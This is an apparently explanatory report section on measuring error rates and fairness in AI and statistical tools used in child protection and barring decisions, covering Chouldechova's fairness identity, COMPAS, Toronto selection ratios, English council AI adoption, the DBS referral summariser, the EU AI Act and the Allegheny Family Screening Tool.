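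Flags in the archive appear to cluster strongly within cases. The 5,261 flagged reports for mothers belong to only 2,153 of the 12,607 cases, so a case with any flags has 2.4 flagged reports on average, although the average case has only 2.4 reports in total. If flags had fallen at random, about 37% of cases of average length would have had at least one, but the actual share of cases was 17% for mothers and 19% for fathers. Some parents do resist for years, and we cannot tell from the counts whether the clustering reflects this or repeated misreading. The share of cases flagged would also be this close to the share of reports flagged if the software had labelled each case from a single report, contrary to the description in the preprint.

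The any-report rule also has an advantage, because it overlooks a parent who was uncooperative in two reports only if the model misses both. This would happen to 4% of such mothers and 10% of such fathers if misses were independent. Among cases with five reports, requiring two flags would cut the share wrongly marked to 0.5% for mothers and 3.6% for fathers. But fathers would then be seven times as likely as mothers to be wrongly marked, up from about two and a half times, and the two-flag rule would overlook most parents who were uncooperative only once.

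### Why fairness criteria conflict

An agency that wants to treat groups equally must first choose which error measure to equalize. Among $N$ people, a model makes $Nb(1-m)$ correct flags and $N(1-b)f$ false ones, so its precision $p$ is:

$$p=\frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m)+(1-b)f}$$

Solving for the false flag rate gives the identity that Chouldechova (2017) published in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

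$$f=\frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot(1-m)$$

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different base rates, their false flag rates must differ. Suppose precision is 80% and the miss rate is 10% in both groups. If the base rate is 10% in the first group and 30% in the second, the false flag rates are 2.5% and 9.6%. A cooperative parent in the second group is then almost four times as likely to be falsely flagged as one in the first, even though 80% of flags are correct in both groups.

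Chouldechova used the identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that its precision was about the same for both groups. Both were right, because recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, which made unequal error rates unavoidable if precision was equal. Equalizing the false flag rates while keeping precision equal would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who did reoffend.

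The conflict is milder when a model is very accurate. With 98% precision in the example above, the false flag rates would be 0.2% and 0.8%. The conflict also eases if an agency accepts roughly equal precision. Chouldechova found that allowing a difference of even five percentage points made a wide range of error rates possible.

Similar base rates also remove most of the conflict. The corrected base rates for Zurich are both about 20%, so they do not make extra errors about fathers unavoidable, and better labels for fathers could improve all the measures at once. If "True" has its less likely meaning, the base rates are about 25% and 40%, and some of the imbalance would be unavoidable.

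### Choosing a criterion

Which error rate to equalize depends on what happens after a flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal miss rates for a screening test that triggers a second look, and equal false flag rates for decisions about detention, where a false flag takes away someone's liberty without cause. Chouldechova also points out that some risk tools direct help to people. With those tools, the families the model misses are the ones that lose out.

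Equalizing error rates does not necessarily help the group that was worse off. In a worked example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, using the same cutoff for both groups gives false flag rates of 26.7% in group A and 9.3% in group B. Lowering the cutoff for group B raises its false flag rate to 26.9% and reduces its miss rate from 52.6% to 26.6%, close to group A's 28.2%, but nobody in group A is better off.

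*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) objects to using false flag rates to measure a group's welfare. Adding many low-risk people to a group increases the rate's denominator, which lowers the rate without changing any decision about the others. A child protection agency could reduce its false flag rate for Black families by opening files on more Black families who plainly pose no danger, even though this would put more families under scrutiny. The rate can still help researchers check how well a model reads records, but they should compare similar kinds of records, since many easy ones can hide errors on the difficult ones.

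### When few families can be selected

Even equally accurate scores can produce very unequal selection when an agency has few places to offer. Moon and colleagues studied this in *The Accuracy Trap* with their Toronto risk scores (the share of a family's notes without progress), based on a small Llama model's labels for 37,201 notes from 2022 to 2025. The average was 0.443 for 178 families served by teams in Inner Toronto and 0.385 for 405 families in Outer Toronto. The researchers then simulated an agency that selects the families with the highest scores:

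| Families selected overall | Inner Toronto | Outer Toronto | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97.0% | 93.9% | 1.03 |
| 45% | 49.7% | 42.9% | 1.2 |
| 25% | 32.6% | 21.5% | 1.5 |
| 5% | 9.1% | 3.2% | 2.8 |

The ratio grows because a bell curve falls off steeply in its tail. If two groups' averages lie half a standard deviation apart, a cutoff at the lower average selects 69% of one group and 50% of the other. A cutoff two standard deviations higher selects 6.7% and 2.3%. For bell-shaped scores and very high cutoffs, Moon and colleagues show that the ratio $D$ grows approximately as:

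$$D\propto e^{t\rho\Delta}$$

Here $t$ is the cutoff, $\Delta$ is the gap between the groups' average underlying risk, and $\rho$ now measures how closely the score tracks that risk. Noise in the scores occasionally gives lower-ranked families a chance, so a more accurate ranking produces a larger ratio. The team calls this the accuracy trap. They found the same pattern between Black and white patients in US breast cancer records.

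The Toronto evidence is weaker than the formula suggests. Selecting 5% of the 583 families yields only 29, about 16 from Inner Toronto and 13 from Outer Toronto, so the approximate 95% interval for the ratio is wide, from 1.4 to 5.8. The team varied accuracy by adding random noise to the existing scores, but does not report rescaling the scores first. Without rescaling, a nominal accuracy of 0.9 would leave a correlation of only about 0.4 with the original scores, because the added noise would be much larger than the differences between families. The experiment also cannot show what would happen if the labels became more accurate than they are now.

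Unequal label errors could have produced much of the regional gap. The paper gives no error rates by region, but in the team's earlier check, the false flag rate for progress differed by 8.8 percentage points between shorter and longer cases. If it differed that much between regions, and half of all notes showed no real progress, the average risk scores would differ by 0.044 even if families in both regions progressed equally. The observed gap was 0.058.

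The agency would want a larger ratio of Inner Toronto's selection rate to Outer Toronto's if Inner Toronto families need more help and selection provides it, but a larger ratio is a serious problem if selection brings surveillance or the scores are wrong. Moon and colleagues suggest that agencies check how the ratio changes with the number of places, and consider a lottery among families with similar scores. With places for 5% of families, a lottery among the highest-scoring quarter would give Inner Toronto families a 6.5% chance and Outer Toronto families a 4.3% chance, reducing the ratio from 2.8 to 1.5. Each family in the highest-scoring 5% would then have a one-in-five chance of a place, instead of the guaranteed place it would get under the ranking.

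## What is known about systems in use

Most studies so far have tested models on stored records, before any agency relied on the results. Children's services in England already use AI widely, but very little public information exists about how accurate their tools are for different groups. The most common tools write or summarise records rather than classify people.

### AI in English children's services

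The fullest figures come from the Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children’s social care* (2026), a survey of the 151 authorities responsible for children's social care. In November and December 2025, 110 of them replied, and 79% of those used AI in children's services. The share among all 151 is between 58% and 85%, depending on how many of the other 41 use it.

Of the 87 authorities that used AI, 95% used Microsoft Copilot, a general assistant built into office software, and 53% used Magic Notes, which turns recorded conversations into draft case notes. The association asked which tools authorities had but did not ask how they used them. Staff can use Copilot to tidy up an email, summarise a file or sort parents by how well they cooperate, so the survey does not show how many authorities used AI for classification.

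Other evidence suggests that classification is uncommon. *AI in local government* (2026), a review of 101 council case studies, found that the most frequent uses were note-taking, transcription and translation, with some predictive analytics. The Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025), a survey covering all council services, found that 20% of councils used predictive AI, but only a third of councils replied, and the association warns that the results are not representative. In its call for evidence, *AI and other digital technology in children's social care* (March 2026), the government acknowledged that it knew little about how authorities used AI in practice.

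Transcription and summarising still affect classification because they produce the text that a classifier later reads. Suppose a father explains that he missed a meeting because of a night shift, and the transcription tool leaves the explanation out. The classifier will find only the missed meeting, and an expert who checks the label against the file will agree with it because the expert sees the same incomplete record. A confusion matrix based on summaries would not show omissions like those in Rickman's London experiment, where one model's summaries played down women's health problems.

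Global Government Forum's *Scribe and prejudice?* reports that councils choosing between transcription tools have no detailed information about how the products compare on accuracy or bias. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) describes an Ada Lovelace Institute study that interviewed 39 social workers from 17 councils. The researchers found that evaluations put efficiency ahead of outcomes for people, and that social workers disagreed widely about the tools' accuracy.

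Many councils would also struggle to measure group differences themselves. In the 2026 survey, a third of the 110 authorities had staff who used methods such as significance testing on children's services data. About half of those, 18 authorities, rated the staff as well trained in these methods.

### AI summaries of barring referrals

One public body, the Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), has published some details of its testing. The DBS keeps the lists of people whom the law bars from working with children or vulnerable adults. In October 2026 it published a transparency record for a tool that summarises the evidence in new referrals. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the record at length. The tool searches the documents in a referral, and a language model writes a summary with citations to them. Caseworkers get the summary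 when they first open the case, but they still review the evidence and make every decision. A team of about 16 handles roughly 1,200 referrals a month.

The DBS tested the tool on invented cases, then on 15 redacted cases of up to 60 pages each, and then on about 140 real ones. The record lists inaccuracies and omissions among the risks. The safeguards include automated checks, human verification and quality checks on a sample of cases. Illingworth found no published accuracy figure for the tool, so outsiders cannot compare its accuracy between groups.

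The automated checks test whether the summary follows from the passages the search found but, as Illingworth points out, not whether the search found the right passages. The Zurich retrieval method had the same weakness. A DBS summary could leave out the one page that describes an assault and still pass every automated check. Quality checks would catch the omission only if the checker read the full file and the sample included cases that caseworkers had closed at this first stage.

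The test on 140 cases was too small to show much about differences between groups, whatever it found. Even if none of the 140 summaries had left out anything important, Wilson's interval would allow for serious omissions in up to 2.7% of referrals, or about 32 a month. If the tool left out something important in 8% of referrals about one group and 16% about another, a comparison of 70 cases from each group would have about a 31% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance would require about 255 cases per group, or 510 in total, which the DBS receives in about two weeks. The obstacle is the time people would need to read the full files and compare them with the summaries.

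### Duties on British public bodies

Central government departments must publish records like the one from the DBS, but *Algorithmic transparency recording standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages the wider public sector to do so. A council can therefore use a classifier on case files without any public record of it.

On 20 November 2026 the government published its first guidance on AI for both children's and adults' social care. *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (Department for Education, 2026) sets out the joint position of the education and health departments, mainly for local authorities. It is non-statutory, so it creates no new legal duty to test for bias or publish accuracy by group. The press release, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026), lists the guidance's key principles as governance,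 accountability, data protection and professional oversight.

The press release reports that in a pilot in Swindon's adult social care, the average time to write up an assessment fell from 4 hours to 1.5, but it gives no error rates for the assessments. A tool that saves this much time may be worth having even if it makes a few more mistakes, but a council cannot judge that if it has measured only the time.

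Older guidance from the Department for Education, *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024), covers tools closer to the classifiers in this field. It is written for authorities that build such tools for children's social care and includes chapters on reducing bias and on testing. It is not binding either.

The public sector equality duty legally requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect people with protected characteristics such as sex and race. The Local Government Association's *Responsibly buying AI* explains that councils remain responsible for assessing and monitoring these effects when they pay a company to process data with AI. A supplier's assurances do not satisfy the duty. But the duty does not specify a measure, so one council might compare miss rates for mothers and fathers while another writes a general assessment without error rates.

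### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services. That category probably includes a tool that helps decide which families receive support, but probably not a classifier that only produces research statistics, like the one in Zurich. The Act generally does not cover Swiss or British authorities that use a tool in their own countries.

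The developer of a high-risk system must state in its technical documentation how accurate the system is overall and for the specific groups of people it is meant for. The instructions for users must also describe performance for these groups "when appropriate". Neither document has to give separate rates for misses and false flags, so a developer could report equal accuracy for two groups without mentioning that the model misses the condition far more often in one of them. Regulators can ask for the technical documentation, but the developer does not have to publish it.

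These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. An agency can already ask for the same figures before it signs a contract.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Researchers have studied the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which is a statistical risk score and not a language model, in far more detail than any of these systems. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used it since August 2016 when someone reports a concern about a child. It uses county records, including those of earlier child protection contact, jail stays and public mental health services, to estimate how likely the agency is to remove the child from home within two years. Staff see a score from 1 to 20 and decide whether to investigate.

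Before the launch, the developers used their model to score past reports. The journalist Dan Hurley wrote in *The New York Times Magazine* in 2018 that staff had investigated 48% of the lowest-risk families and turned away 27% of the highest-risk ones. Because the model assigned the risk levels, these figures measure how often staff and the model disagreed, not the human screeners' false flag and miss rates.

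In an evaluation published in 2019, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University compared decisions made before and after the launch. They judged each decision by later events, such as whether investigators opened a case and whether someone soon reported the child again. By this standard, staff became somewhat better at choosing which families to investigate, and the gap in case openings between Black and white children narrowed. Repeat reports did not become less common among children whom staff had not investigated.

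*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports a less favourable result. If the county had followed the scores alone, the share of reported children selected for investigation would have been an estimated 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. Staff reduced the gap to 9 points by departing from the scores. County officials called the comparison hypothetical because the tool never makes the decision by itself. The two studies do not contradict each other, since this one compares staff decisions with the scores alone, and the other compares staff decisions made with and without the tool.

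Neither gap is a difference in error rates. A 9-point gap in investigations could reflect real differences in danger, unequal errors or both. To separate them, researchers need to know which children were in danger, but the county's data contain only what the agency later did. Virginia Eubanks made a similar objection to the tool's input data in *Automating Inequality* (2018). She argued that the tool mistakes poverty for bad parenting because families who rely on public services have far more records in county databases than families who pay for private help.

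Misses are especially hard to measure in such a system. If staff turn a report away, nobody visits the family, and the agency is less likely to remove the child even if the child is in danger. The low score then looks correct. Suppose each of two groups has 100 children in danger, and the tool gives low scores to 20 of them in each group. If the agency receives another report on 10 of the 20 in the first group and 5 of the 20 in the second, it will calculate a miss rate of 11% for the first group (10 of 90 known cases) and 6% for the second (5 of 85). The true rate is 20% in both groups. The gap appears only because neighbours, teachers and doctors report one group more readily than the other.

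### What monitoring can detect

A tool that reads case files has the same problem if staff check only the records it flags. In this invented example, a classifier processes reports on 1,000 mothers and 1,000 fathers every month, and 200 of each lack cooperation:

| | Mothers | Fathers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 180 | 140 |
| False flags | 20 | 16 |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |
| Misses | 20 | 60 |
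| Miss rate | 10% | 30% |

Staff who read every flagged report will find that nine in ten flags are correct, for mothers and fathers alike. They will also notice that the tool flags 200 mothers and only 156 fathers, and may conclude that fathers cooperate more. They will not see the 60 fathers the tool missed, because those fathers' reports were never flagged.

The agency can find the parents the tool misses by having people read a random sample of unflagged reports, spread over time. Reading 50 reports for mothers and 50 for fathers each month would take about 17 hours, at the Zurich estimate of ten minutes per report. After a year, the readers would have found about 15 missed mothers and 43 missed fathers, enough to establish that the tool misses more fathers than mothers.

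Tracking the share of flagged records takes almost no effort and can expose a sudden fault, such as a software update that stops the tool from flagging anyone. It is much less useful for detecting gradual changes. The Zurich archive grew by about 165 reports a month, of which the largest model flagged roughly 18% for each parent. Chance alone moves a monthly share of that size by up to 6 points in either direction. If the miss rate for fathers rose from 32% to 50%, the flagged share would fall by only about 3.6 points. That drop could easily go unnoticed in a single month's figures but would probably be visible in a full year's, where the margin is 1.7 points. Even then, the agency could not tell from the flags alone whether the tool had got worse or fathers had started to cooperate more.

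Each new model needs a separate test. In Zurich, the accuracy gap between mothers and fathers reversed between the smallest and the largest Qwen3 model. A council that tested one version of a tool therefore knows little about the next, and suppliers of general assistants often change the underlying model. If the council kept a set of expert-labelled records and ran every new version on it, it would at least detect large shifts before staff used the results.

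Counts of staff corrections can hide unequal accuracy, because caseworkers see the tool's label before deciding whether to correct it and may accept a plausible mistake. Many agencies will still be tempted to use these counts, since staff make corrections in the course of their work. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 20 mothers and 40 fathers. If staff notice 90% of the mistakes about mothers and 45% of those about fathers, they will correct 18 labels in each group. The counts will be equal, although the tool made twice as many mistakes about fathers. This could happen if staff know less about fathers, as research on social work practice suggests they often do.

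For a time, a technical fault caused the Allegheny tool to display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This is somewhat reassuring, but those staff could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records. A caseworker who reads an AI summary in place of the file has less to compare it with.

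Complaints can reveal some false flags, but only if people know what the file says about them. In the Local Government Association's survey, 5% of authorities had technology that let parents view their children's care records. The DBS writes to people it intends to bar, giving them the evidence against them and eight weeks to respond. If staff wrongly close a referral at the first stage, the person referred gets no such letter and has no reason to complain.
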